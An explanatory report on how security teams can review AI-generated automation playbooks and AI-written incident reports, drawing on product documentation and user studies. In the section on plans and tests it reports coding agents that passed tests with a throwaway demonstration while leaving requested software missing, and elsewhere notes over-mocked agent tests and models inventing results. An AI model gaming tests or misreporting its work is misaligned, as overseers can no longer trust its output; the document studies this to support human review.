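Microsoft defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect or incomplete output, mainly because the mistakes are hard to detect. Both of its Sentinel examples concern not the playbook generator but a feature that summarizes related log events as "behaviors". An analyst might treat a neutral summary as a confirmed threat, or assume that no summary means no suspicious activity. The equivalent danger with the generator is that someone activates a playbook because its explanation sounds right.

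Microsoft offers advice that would reduce this danger. It tells teams to review the code line by line before trusting a playbook with live incidents, and suggests starting in a monitoring-only mode, in which the playbook logs actions without taking irreversible steps. The line-by-line review is important because the generator doesn't validate its own code.

A generated playbook can have up to 5,000 lines. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, reviewing all of the longest one would take nearly 17 hours. Most playbooks should be far shorter, and a 150-line one would take half an hour. Marcel_Graewer hoped that workflows that took too much work to build by hand might now be worth a 15-minute conversation with the generator. Adding half an hour of review would triple that time. It would probably still be quicker than writing the code by hand, but the team has to find someone who can review the code.

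For anything that can disable an account, the application card is a better guide than Microsoft's marketing, which encourages a more relaxed attitude. In its announcements for the RSA Conference in March 2026, Microsoft told customers they could "vibe code complex automations" and feel confident in the results because of built-in testing and documentation. Vibe coding usually means describing software to a model and accepting the code with little or no reading, which is nearly the opposite of the application card's instructions.

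The same announcements contain a stronger argument for the generator. A security architect at BlueVoyant, a customer, praised it for combining AI-assisted coding with "deterministic outcomes". A saved playbook follows the same code on every run, unless that code calls a model, so a reviewer can approve something fixed. A reviewer can examine much less in advance when an agent decides what to do for each alert separately.

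### From preview to general release

Microsoft's release notes listed the generator as a preview in February 2026. By May it was generally available, according to Devicebase's *Generate playbooks using AI in Microsoft Sentinel is now generally available (GA)* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's later release note. The application card still labels the generator a preview, so that label is out of date.

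The code still needed checking after general availability, the point at which a vendor usually considers a product ready for everyday use. Bertram's tutorial, written after the general release, still lists the lack of automatic validation as a limitation. In November, Microsoft also made playbooks generally available in Defender's integrated SOC product, but that announcement covers playbooks as a whole and contains no evidence about the quality of generated ones.

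Generated playbooks use only Python, can't load external libraries and accept only alerts as input, so the reviewer has fewer hidden components to investigate. But runs can't last longer than ten minutes, which makes generated playbooks a poor fit for run-time approval. A playbook that emails a manager at 2 a.m. and waits for an answer would time out before the manager replied.

### Previews, canvases and readable files

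Google's security operations product, Google SecOps, shows the user the finished workflow, called a playbook, before it is created. According to Google Cloud's *Create and edit a playbook with Gemini*, the user chooses a folder and an environment, writes a prompt in English for Google's Gemini model, and sees the proposed playbook in a preview pane. The user can then refine the prompt or select "Create Playbook". The user doesn't approve a separate plan first, so they check the idea and its implementation at the same time.

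Gemini assembles the playbook from triggers, actions and conditions, and can use only integrations that the customer has already installed. This prevents some of the errors possible in free-form Python, such as a badly written web request, but Gemini can still choose the wrong component. If a user asks for more information about a file without naming a service, Gemini searches the installed integrations for the best fit. The reviewer should check that choice, because the company may not want to send files to that service.

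Google shows the versions before and after an edit. This helps because Gemini can delete steps, move them and change the trigger. A user who asks for an extra notification might notice in the comparison that an account check has disappeared. The comparison is less useful for finding a mistake that was already there, since it appears in both versions.

Gemini can't edit conditions in an existing playbook, although conditions often determine whether a drastic action happens. One of Google's sample prompts blocks an internet address if it is in Iran or China and more than five scanning engines on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses, flag it as malicious. If the playbook joined those two tests with "or" instead of "and", it would block every address in both countries. The user would have to notice the mistake in the preview or correct it by hand later.

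*Accelerating SOAR*, Ninichuck's Google guide to the assistant, is for experienced users of the product. They are the right audience, because a playbook can look complete in the preview and still contain errors.

Splunk's Automation Builder Agent works beside the canvas where users arrange a playbook's blocks. It places its suggestions on the canvas, and the user accepts them in the chat, according to Splunk's *Use the Automation Builder Agent to build and understand playbooks*. Splunk tells customers to review and test a playbook before marking it active. The agent can also change a single filter or setting without rewriting the rest of the playbook, so users have less to review at a time.

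In the same chat used for drafting, a user can also ask the agent to run a playbook. If the run fails, the agent can locate the failure and propose a fix. It can also look for problems outside the playbook, such as permissions on an asset, and correct them on request if it controls the item.

These abilities make repairs faster, but they weaken the boundary between a draft and a live action. Someone who asks the agent to "run this and see if it works" may think they are still writing the playbook, when the run actually quarantines a computer. If the agent corrects a permission, that change is outside the playbook's logic, so a colleague who later reviews the blocks on the canvas could approve all of them without realizing that the agent had widened what they can do. A careful buyer would check whether the agent will run a playbook that nobody has marked active, and which settings it can change.

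Splunk's *Guided Automation Using Real Incident Data for Easier Playbook Building* describes a useful testing aid, introduced with version 6.3.1 of its SOAR software, that shows the output of each block using data from a real incident. Seeing an empty result in the third block is much easier than deducing from the finished playbook that something went wrong. Splunk adds that such tools work only when the person building the playbook understands both the data and the process. Splunk also says it checks its AI assistant's accuracy by comparing its answers with correct ones on a varied set of test questions, but it gives no scores in that description.

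Elastic's assistant writes workflows in YAML, a plain-text format that lists each step and its settings. Erkailo's *Elastic Workflows GA* explains that Elastic chose YAML partly because people can review it and language models write it well. The user describes the workflow, then reviews, refines and deploys the result. Workflows became generally available in version 9.4, but writing them from natural language was still in technical preview.

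Many people find YAML easier to read than Python, since they can tell what a step does from a name like "cases.createCase". Elastic also checks each step against a definition of the information it accepts. This should catch some malformed steps, but it doesn't test whether creating a case was the right response. A YAML file can also set whether its workflow is enabled. Both of Erkailo's sample workflows have the line "enabled: true" near the top, so a reviewer who expects a new workflow to start disabled should look for that line before deploying it. A separate step can pause a live workflow for human input, but only if the author includes it.

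The table compares the authoring gates in the four products.

| Product | What the reviewer sees | What blocks execution | Who may activate | Testing offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sentinel | A plan, then Python code, an explanation and a flow diagram | Sentinel saves the playbook disabled, and alerts can't start it without a rule | A user with playbook permissions; a Sentinel Contributor writes the rule | Optional run on a chosen alert, with approval before changes |
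| Google SecOps | A preview, or before-and-after versions of an edit | The user must select "Create Playbook"; Google's Gemini instructions include no separate activation step | The Gemini instructions name no role | The Gemini instructions include no test |
| Splunk SOAR | Suggested blocks on the canvas | The user must accept the blocks and mark the playbook active, but the agent can also run playbooks on request | The agent's instructions name no role | Runs on request, and block-by-block output from real incident data |
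| Elastic | Editable YAML | The user must deploy the workflow and should check its "enabled" line | The user who deploys it | Automatic checks on the form of each step |

Google customers in particular should check whether a new playbook starts out enabled before treating "Create Playbook" as a safe way to save a draft.

Swimlane advertises the automatic checking that Microsoft's generator lacks. It says its playbook agent validates and corrects every generated step "behind the scenes", which makes the result "immediately deployable". Automatic checks are useful because they spare reviewers from looking for missing fields, but a valid step can still disable the wrong person's account. Hiding the corrections also deprives reviewers of a useful warning, because a step that the software had to repair four times probably deserves a closer look.

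### What each gate can catch

Suppose a team adds an exception to Microsoft's sample request, so that the workflow should disable a compromised account unless the account is on a list of protected accounts. The generator proposes a correct plan that includes a check against this list, and the analyst approves it.

But the code compares the full sign-in name from the alert, such as john.doe@contoso.com, with a list that contains only short names, such as john.doe. The names never match, so the workflow treats every protected account as an ordinary one. Approving the plan couldn't have prevented this, because the faulty comparison didn't exist at that point.

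The documentation may not help either, because the model writes it as well as the code and may describe what the user asked for rather than what the code does. The explanation would then describe a workflow that skips protected accounts, and the flow diagram would show a branch for them, whether or not the code does this. Babic's account of the generator places a workflow diagram in Plan mode, before the code, so that diagram can show only the plan.

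Comparing the explanation with the original request catches some mistakes. If the model misinterpreted the request as an instruction to disable only protected accounts, the explanation would probably repeat the error, and the analyst could spot it. But if the explanation matches the request and the code doesn't, someone has to read the code or observe what it does to find the mistake.

People make this kind of mistake too. Erkailo's post describes a sample workflow as assigning the on-call analyst to a new case and setting the severity according to a risk score. The YAML below that description has no assignment step and gives every new case high severity. The author may have shortened the example for a blog post, but a reader who trusted the description would expect an analyst to receive each case, when the case could remain unassigned.

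A test on a real alert would reveal the faulty comparison only if the alert concerned a protected account. With an ordinary employee's account, the workflow would correctly disable it and the test would pass. A reviewer has a better chance of noticing the fault in Splunk's block-by-block view, since the two forms of the name might appear in neighboring blocks. Elastic's checks on the form of each step would probably accept the comparison, because both values are text.

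A narrow rule limits the damage from a faulty comparison but can also delay its discovery. If the rule covers only test accounts at first, the team may not notice the mistake until it extends the rule to other accounts.

Code that passes every gate can also become wrong later. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that Sentinel would standardize how it names accounts in incidents and alerts, giving preference to the part of the sign-in name before the "@". It warned that this might affect existing playbooks and asked customers to update their automation by July 1, 2026. A playbook that correctly compared full sign-in names in May could therefore have stopped recognizing protected accounts in July, even though nobody had changed its code.

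## Checking a generated workflow before switching it on

A generated workflow usually looks finished, with sensible step names, an explanation that matches the request and code that runs. The workflow that mistakenly compared john.doe@contoso.com with john.doe could have had all of these. A reviewer is more likely to find such a mistake by following an alert through the workflow, from the condition that starts it to the text it leaves in a ticket. The table lists the checks in that order for workflows that isolate computers or disable accounts. A file hash, in the second row, is a short code that identifies a file by its contents.

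| Check | What a wrong version looks like | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition tests a field that never holds the expected value, or it matches far more alerts than the team intended | Count how many of last month's alerts match, and read a sample |
| Data passed between steps | The reputation lookup receives the file's name instead of its hash | Run one past alert and compare each step's input with the alert itself |
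| Branches and missing values | An alert with no user name takes the "not protected" branch | Invent one alert for each branch, and one with each field empty |
| Destructive actions | The workflow isolates every computer that the alert mentions, including a server | Simulate an alert that names a critical server, and read the list of proposed actions |
| Permissions of stored credentials | Credentials for looking up users can also disable them | Use the same credentials to try disabling a dummy account, which should fail |
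| Behavior on failure | The isolation request times out and the workflow carries on as if it had worked | Point the step at a test address that never answers |
| Text written into tickets | The ticket says "account disabled" whatever happened, or includes a password | Make the action fail, then read the ticket |

### A playbook that would never have run

The trigger comes first because the other checks don't matter if the workflow never starts. In an example from Ninichuck's guide for Google, the prompt asked Gemini for a playbook that starts on a malware alert from CrowdStrike, a company whose software watches computers for attacks. The playbook was to isolate the affected computer, check the file's hash against threat intelligence from Google's Mandiant security research unit, and email the results to the security team. Gemini produced all these steps, but its trigger would never have fired.

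The trigger looked for CrowdStrike in a field called ProductName. That field contains "Rules" for every alert from Google SecOps's own detection rules, whichever vendor's data set off the rule. The corrected trigger in the guide looks for CrowdStrike in the product_type field instead.

The condition "ProductName equals CrowdStrike" reads like a correct translation of the request, so an analyst could compare the playbook with the prompt and find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know how Google SecOps fills in that field, check it in a real alert, or count how many past alerts the condition matches. If the team received 40 CrowdStrike malware alerts last month and the condition matches none of them, the condition is wrong.

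A test written by the same model could repeat the mistake, especially if it uses a mock, a stand-in for a real component. The trigger would fire on an invented alert with "CrowdStrike" in the wrong field. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of the test changes that coding agents submit add mocks, compared with 26% of other test changes. Mocks are useful because they prevent a routine test from isolating a real computer, but the trigger needs a test on a real alert.

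The isolation step had a smaller fault, an unneeded customer ID that the guide says to delete. An unnecessary value is a good reason to look up what every other setting in the step does. One of them makes the step isolate every computer named in the alert. The guide calls this the best-practice setting, which is fair when the alert concerns one infected laptop. If the alert also named a file server that the laptop had contacted, the playbook could isolate the server as well.

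The order of the steps is also worth checking. The playbook isolates the computer before it looks up the file in Mandiant, so if Mandiant reports that the file is harmless, the computer is isolated anyway and the result only appears in the email. The prompt specified this order, and isolating the computer immediately is often sensible with malware. A team that wanted the isolation to depend on the lookup result would have to ask for a condition.

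The step's "Fail if Timeout" option was on, so if the isolation doesn't finish in time, the playbook stops and an analyst has to intervene. Ninichuck would rather turn the option off and add a condition that gives the analyst a manual check. This seems better, because stopping the playbook also cancels the Mandiant lookup and the email while an infected computer is still on the network. Either design is much safer than one that ignores the timeout.

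Gemini did the email well. It collected the results of the earlier steps into a structured message, which is tedious to do by hand.

### Why silence is harder to notice than failure

A playbook that fails halfway leaves an error, an unfinished ticket or an annoyed colleague, but the CrowdStrike playbook would have left no sign of failure because it would never have run. The console would list it as active, and the team would assume it was isolating infected computers, since a month without runs would look the same as a month without malware. The team would probably discover the mistake during an attack, when an analyst found a computer still connected hours after the playbook should have isolated it.

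It is also easy to look in the wrong place for the results of a generated playbook's runs. Bertram notes that in Sentinel they appear in each incident's Activity tab, not in the Sentinel Health table. Someone who monitors only the table could not tell whether the playbook had run successfully or had not run at all.

To catch a playbook that fails to start, the team can compare the number of alerts that should have started it each week with the number of times it ran. A mismatch such as twelve alerts and no runs would be obvious. The team has to count the alerts with a separate search, because a count that reused the playbook's condition would also come to zero. For a rare type of alert, the team can send a harmless test alert once a month to check that the playbook runs.

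### Mistakes in the data and the branches

It helps to ask who can set each value the workflow uses. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an AI assistant built a web service for updating user profiles. The code took the user's ID from the incoming request instead of the login session, so anyone could have changed another person's profile by sending that person's ID. A security workflow can have the same flaw, and tests with genuine data would not reveal it. For example, the sender's address on an email is easy to forge, so a workflow that disables the account named as the sender of a phishing email would let an attacker lock out any employee.

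Some mistakes are already in the prompt. One sample prompt in Ninichuck's guide asks for a playbook that removes a phishing email from all inboxes if its link is malicious and its sender is an active employee. Those conditions suit an attack from a colleague's hijacked account, but an ordinary phishing email from an outsider would fail the second one and stay in every inbox. A playbook that followed the prompt exactly would have this gap. Comparing the playbook with the prompt would not reveal it, but simulating an email from an outside sender would.

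Another sample prompt concerns large file transfers. If the user is an executive or an administrator, the playbook suspends the account, posts a notification, and then creates an approval step for a senior analyst "before any further action is taken". A reviewer who scanned the playbook for an approval step would find one, but it comes after the suspension, so the account is suspended without anyone's approval. The team may want this, since a thief could copy a lot of data while the analyst reads the log.

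A program can check the order of steps. Barbieri, de Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, had language models from two providers draft response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. A rule-based checker then compared the plans with the organization's policy on mandatory steps, their order and their approvals. It removed 466 actions that required approval and broke the rules, without reducing how many of the tasks in the human analysts' plans were covered. Adding the same policy text to the prompt moved the two providers' results in opposite directions, so putting a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. This kind of checker can catch an approval in the wrong place, but it would miss a trigger that tests the wrong field unless somebody had written a rule about that field.

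### Credentials, failures and tickets

A reviewer can check permissions by listing the code's requests and matching each one to a permission. Bertram's walkthrough starts with SecurityAlert.Read.All, which lets a playbook read alerts, and adds others only as the workflow requires them. Permissions that no request uses are excessive. If a permission is missing, the request that needs it will fail, possibly after the workflow has already notified the help desk that the account was disabled.

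The reviewer should also check which system each profile connects to. Sentinel doesn't allow changes to a profile's web address or login method after creation, so a team can't switch one profile between a test system and its live ticket system. The test needs its own profile, and switching to the live profile changes the workflow, so somebody should review that change.

Failure handling is easiest to check if the prompt specifies it. In Bertram's sample prompt for Jira, a ticket system, the playbook must add a comment to the incident if Jira returns an error, and retry no more than once. The limit is sensible because an error doesn't always mean the request failed. If Jira created the ticket but its reply got lost, every retry adds a duplicate. A duplicate ticket is a nuisance, but a repeated password reset could lock out an employee who had just signed in again.

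Reviewers should check the ticket text because people act on it later. The workflow should write "account disabled" only after Entra ID confirms it. Bertram also tells reviewers to look for secrets in comments and incident notes, because far more people may see them there than can open the stored profile.

Google Cloud's *Create actions with Gemini in the IDE* describes how Gemini writes the Python code for a new action in Google SecOps. Playbooks can then use the action as a block. The user first sees a preview with a description, inputs and outputs, then reviews the code, sets details such as the timeout, and enables the action. Google recommends requesting code in a single module to make it easier to review. Someone who later approves a playbook containing that block sees only its name and settings, so they should find out whether anyone read the code.

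### What each kind of check misses

Only reading the code can reveal what a workflow would do with an alert that nobody has thought to test. But it can't reveal facts from outside the code, such as what ProductName contains, and it is slow. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Playbooks are shorter than most software, so reading them is more practical than these figures suggest.

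Simulation runs the workflow on past or invented cases without affecting real systems. Ninichuck recommends keeping a new playbook inactive while running it in Google's Playbook Simulator, to check that the branches work and that the playbook doesn't isolate a critical server. But the simulation may not test the trigger if the reviewer picks the cases by hand, and it may miss an expired password or a refused permission if it doesn't contact the real systems.

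Past cases are also a poor test of rare branches. If one alert in 500 concerns a protected account, a simulation on 200 past alerts has about a 67% chance of including no such alert. The team would need roughly 1,500 alerts for a 95% chance of including one. Inventing an alert about a protected account takes a few minutes and is certain to test the branch. Thinking of the case is harder, but past incidents, near misses and help desk complaints are good sources of ideas.

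A live-alert test uses real credentials and data, so it finds faults that a simulation can't. But it covers only one path at a time, and its effects are real. It also depends on somebody reading the proposed changes before approving them, which even careful code reviewers may not do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers said they read all or most of their agents' code with care, but 61% of them often let at least one kind of agent action through without looking at it closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. These self-reports suggest that a reviewer who has just spent half an hour on the code may click through the summary of changes that follows.

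In a log-only trial, a form of shadow running, the workflow processes live alerts and logs the actions it would take. This tests the trigger and shows how often the workflow would act and against whom. If the log lists 300 accounts in the first week, the team learns this without locking anybody out. The trial doesn't test the actions themselves. An empty log could mean that the trigger failed or that no relevant alerts arrived, so the team needs a separate count of relevant alerts. Like a test on past cases, a trial of a few weeks may include no rare cases.

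The trial is safe only if the log-only setting applies to every action. If the generated code fails to check the setting before even one action, that action could still disable accounts. Running the trial with read-only credentials prevents this, because the action would fail and leave an error in the log.

A peer reviewer may know things the author doesn't, such as that the payroll account must never go offline or that the term in ProductName is always "Rules". Only 21% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they relied on another developer when reviewing agent-generated code. A colleague who reads the same explanation and looks at the same passing test may repeat the author's mistake, so it is better for the colleague to invent a few test cases before seeing the author's.

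Rank can also influence the reviewer. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. The engineers rated identical code as better when the label named a senior author, but a label saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, and some participants left no comment on them, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. The study doesn't report how many bugs the engineers found. Seniority didn't change the number of comments, so it may affect the verdict more than the search for bugs. A team large enough for anonymity to work can hide the author's name with little effort.

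Some teams may ask another AI model to do the peer review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this on Python functions with one planted bug each. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much a reviewer needed to know beyond the code to spot the bug. One function calculated a rate using the wrong method for its business. In the single-model experiment, all five reviews questioned something else and declared the function correct, because the code never stated which method the business used. The faulty CrowdStrike trigger is the same kind of mistake. A model reviewer, like a new colleague, would do better with a written list of local conventions.

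### How often people find the mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

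In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but in 23 cases they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task involved a billing function that ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of these they looked at it and didn't recognize what it meant.

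Participants' confidence did not reliably show whether they had fixed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest, although some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code after they had found the fault.

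A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When silent defects came right after a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak, but it is still a reason to be wary of a playbook that arrives after a run of good ones.

The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. They improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, but a team could still show reviewers which of the workflows they approved later went wrong.

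Professional experience may not help reviewers much when nobody has told them what to look for. Bappy and colleagues watched 14 professional developers complete tasks with an AI assistant. The instructions didn't mention security, and none of the developers mentioned it in their first prompts, although the researchers had just interviewed them about security. Only two developers caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One recognized the profile flaw on sight, and the other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The two belonged to different experience groups, but 14 developers are too few to show that experience doesn't matter.

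*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had participants write security code with and without an assistant. One of the two tasks involved OAuth, which Sentinel profiles can use to log in to other services. No solution was fully secure, with or without the assistant, yet most participants were confident in theirs. On the OAuth task, five people without the assistant and two with it recognized that their code was insecure. The participants knew that the researchers would evaluate security, so a reminder to "check security" is unlikely to be enough, and the checklist should name the specific faults to look for.

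### Plans and passing tests as proof

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) helps explain how careful people miss so much. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them also at Microsoft. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One looked at only the plan and the end result. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code.

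Participants also skimmed summaries for anything odd and trusted the agent more on subjects they didn't know. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit".

The researchers regard these habits as necessary adaptations to the volume of output. They are necessary for a prototype, but risky for a workflow that disables accounts. The john.doe workflow had a correct plan but incorrect code. A test based on a wrong assumption about ProductName would pass even though the playbook did nothing. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports a more extreme version, in which coding agents that could use the tests while working passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the requested software unused or missing.

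Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study also complained that they had to review the code again after every fix, because the agent might have changed something else. This is a good reason to save the invented alerts, since the reviewer can then rerun them all in minutes after each edit and read only the code that changed.

Labeling code as AI-generated is a poor substitute for such tests. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners. They looked longer at code with an AI label, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but didn't read it more thoroughly. People had written all the code, and the study didn't measure how many faults the participants found. Fourteen participants used the prompt printed in the label, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. A team should therefore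 store the prompt with the workflow, even though the prompt itself may contain the mistake.

### From developers to security analysts

None of these studies tested security analysts on generated playbooks, so the percentages don't transfer directly. Some differences favor the analysts. A playbook is usually shorter than the changes that developers review, and an analyst who handles CrowdStrike alerts every day may know what they contain. The researchers also planted subtle defects, and those in real playbooks may be more obvious.

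The ability to read code is the big difference in the other direction. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate ones 39% and the six beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small, but the pattern is what one would expect. Even the beginners could read simple scripts, whereas an analyst who knows no Python would have to rely on the explanation, the diagram and the tests.

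Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied ten marketing and sales professionals in that position, who read plain-English explanations of data analyses that a model had programmed. The researchers told them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list the flaws and offered a bonus to the best performers. The participants found some real flaws, including technical ones, but they didn't detect any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

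Their knowledge of the subject helped less than one might hope. The participants were generally better at criticizing what an explanation contained than at noticing what it left out. When a model analyzed peaks in sales, most of the marketers didn't notice that it had ignored holidays. An analyst may also overlook a missing exception for the payroll account.

Participants in the study also had an easier task than users of a real product would, because Virk and Liu corrected the explanations by hand to match the code, while a playbook's explanation reaches the user uncorrected.

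In a second survey, of 18 people, the researchers divided the explanations into clear steps. One analysis had a simple flaw: it should have covered a range of prices but tested only one. Eight of nine participants noticed this, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the steps also listed alternative methods, only four of nine noticed it, though the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. Clear steps are useful, but extra technical detail can distract a reader who can't judge it.

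A better role for analysts who can't read code is to decide what the workflow should do before they see it. For example, an analyst can write that an alert about an ordinary laptop should lead to isolation, an alert about the payroll server should lead to a phone call, and an alert with no computer name should open a ticket. Somebody then runs these cases in the simulator, and the analyst compares the results with the list. The analyst doesn't need to know Python, and if the workflow lacks an exception, they see a wrong result instead of having to notice that something is missing. These tests don't cover cases the analyst didn't think of, so a workflow that can isolate computers or disable accounts still needs a reviewer who reads the code.

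## Checking a generated summary or report

A reviewer can test a workflow by running it on an invented alert, but has to check an incident report against the records it describes. Those records are far longer than the report, and some mistakes can't be detected from the report's text alone.

An engineer told Thurner and colleagues that SOC analysts spend a significant amount of time filling in report templates and summarizing alerts, and some of the other participants had tried using a language model for this work. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help making sense of evidence and building context, which is also most of the work of writing a report.

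The harm a mistake does depends on who reads the document. The next shift uses a handover note to see what is unfinished, and a colleague who doubts the note can check the logs. An incident report may go to a lawyer who must decide whether to notify customers and probably can't check anything in it.

### From log entries to sentences

A single incident can produce millions of log entries, most of them about ordinary activity. A model can't read them all at once, so an assistant selects evidence before it writes. It starts from the alert, searches for the names and addresses in it, and uses each result to choose the next search. Then it condenses what it found and fits it into a template.

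*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigating agent that condenses long tool output. When a tool returns more text than a set limit, such as 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent splits the text into segments. A model summarizes the first segment, then updates that summary after reading each remaining one. The model directing the investigation receives only the final summary.

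The model condenses each segment before reading the later ones, so it may drop a sign-in that looks routine in the first segment, even though an entry in the fourth would have shown that it was the attacker's. With long logs, condensing still seems to help overall. Although the complete output fit in GPT-5's context window, the model correctly answered an average of 88% of questions about network traffic with condensing and 82% without it. On shorter material, such as emails and code, it did slightly better without condensing.

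### What goes wrong

A fact that seems invented is often a real one in the wrong place, as when the university SOC's assistant attributed malware to an uninfected computer. Jajodia and colleagues also saw models make up answers or simulate results without evidence, but this was a leading cause of failure only for some of the weaker models they tested.

A report that gets the time wrong tends to get the machine wrong too. Many networks assign addresses to devices temporarily, so one address may belong to a sales laptop at 9:00 and an engineer's at noon. If the assistant mistakes local time for UTC, it looks up who had the address at the wrong hour and names the wrong laptop. The lookup is real and its result is accurate for the hour the assistant searched, but the event happened at a different time.

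Conclusions can also go further than the evidence. Incident reports often include the sentence "No data left the network", but if the assistant searched only the email logs, it can conclude only that it found no sign of data leaving by email.

One early mistake can cause several others. For the two strongest models that Jajodia and colleagues tested, the main cause of failure was a wrong answer to an earlier question. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic could not then analyze the PDF. A reviewer who finds one error should therefore recheck every statement that depended on it, even those that looked fine the first time.

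### Why omissions are the hardest to catch

Summaries leave out most of their source material by design. An omission is a mistake only if the missing fact would have changed what the reader does next, and the reviewer can't judge that without knowing the fact.

An omission is harder for a reviewer to catch than a false sentence, which can at least be checked. The reviewer can confirm that every sentence is true and still approve a report that never mentions a second stolen account. Rereading the report more slowly doesn't help, because the missing information is somewhere else. The marketers in Virk and Liu's study who overlooked the missing holidays had the same difficulty.

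The draft can also narrow the reviewer's search. A report about one account may lead the reviewer to look up only that account, which is probably what the assistant did too. Both would then miss relevant activity elsewhere, so the reviewer's agreement is little evidence that the report is complete.

### Summaries by a model alone and with an analyst

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), nearly all of them at Google, tested generated incident summaries in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*. They ran a series of experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. The task was the last step of an investigation, summarizing the findings for stakeholders, auditors and legal experts. The model either had to reason about the events and write the summary by itself, or it helped an analyst write one. The researchers also asked the analysts what benefits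 and risks they expected.

When the model worked alone, its summaries omitted critical details in 35% of cases and contained factual inaccuracies in 42%. Some summaries may have had both faults, so someone who approved them all unread would accept a faulty one between 42% and 77% of the time.

Omissions deserve at least as much attention as inaccuracies, because correcting every inaccurate sentence would still leave 35% of the summaries without a critical detail.

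When analysts and the model worked together, the analysts needed less effort, and the summaries were more readable and more consistent, which especially helps an auditor who reads dozens of them. These results don't show that the joint summaries were accurate, because analysts can save effort by checking less as well as by typing less. The study supports letting a model write the first draft but gives little support for letting it write the final version. Models have also improved since the experiments, so the 35% and 42% figures are probably too high for a current product.

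### How well models reconstruct an attack

Before a model can write an accurate report, it has to work out what happened. Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models on this with 25 simulated attacks from public training exercises for junior analysts. The models had to answer 229 questions about the attacks, such as whether the network traffic contained evidence of port scanning (probing a machine for ways in) and, if so, which address was responsible. They could run forensic tools on the captured traffic, memory and files.

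| Model | Attacks with every answer correct (of 25) | Average share of answers correct | Wrong answers | Gave up or ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8 | 81.7% | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 80.7% | 14.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 71.0% | 23.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 57.9% | 19.2% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1 | 49.3% | 43.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 41.6% | 35.8% | 26.2% |
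| o3-mini | 1 | 41.1% | 58.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 32.5% | 46.3% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 23.3% | 42.6% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 16.5% | 40.2% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 7.0% | 23.1% | 71.2% |

The rows don't add up to exactly 100% because the researchers averaged correct answers by attack and counted failures by question.

The best model answered about four in five questions correctly but got everything right in only 8 of 25 attacks. Each attack had about nine questions, so one or two mistakes per attack are enough to produce this result. An incident report also contains several findings, so most reports can contain an error even when most findings are correct.

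Stronger models also fail in ways that are harder to notice. GPT-4o gave up on about a quarter of the questions, which would probably appear as a gap in a report. GPT-5 almost never gave up and gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, but wrong answers made up about 77% of its failures, compared with 42% of GPT-4o's. A reviewer of a GPT-5 report would have fewer errors to find, but a larger share of them would look like real findings.

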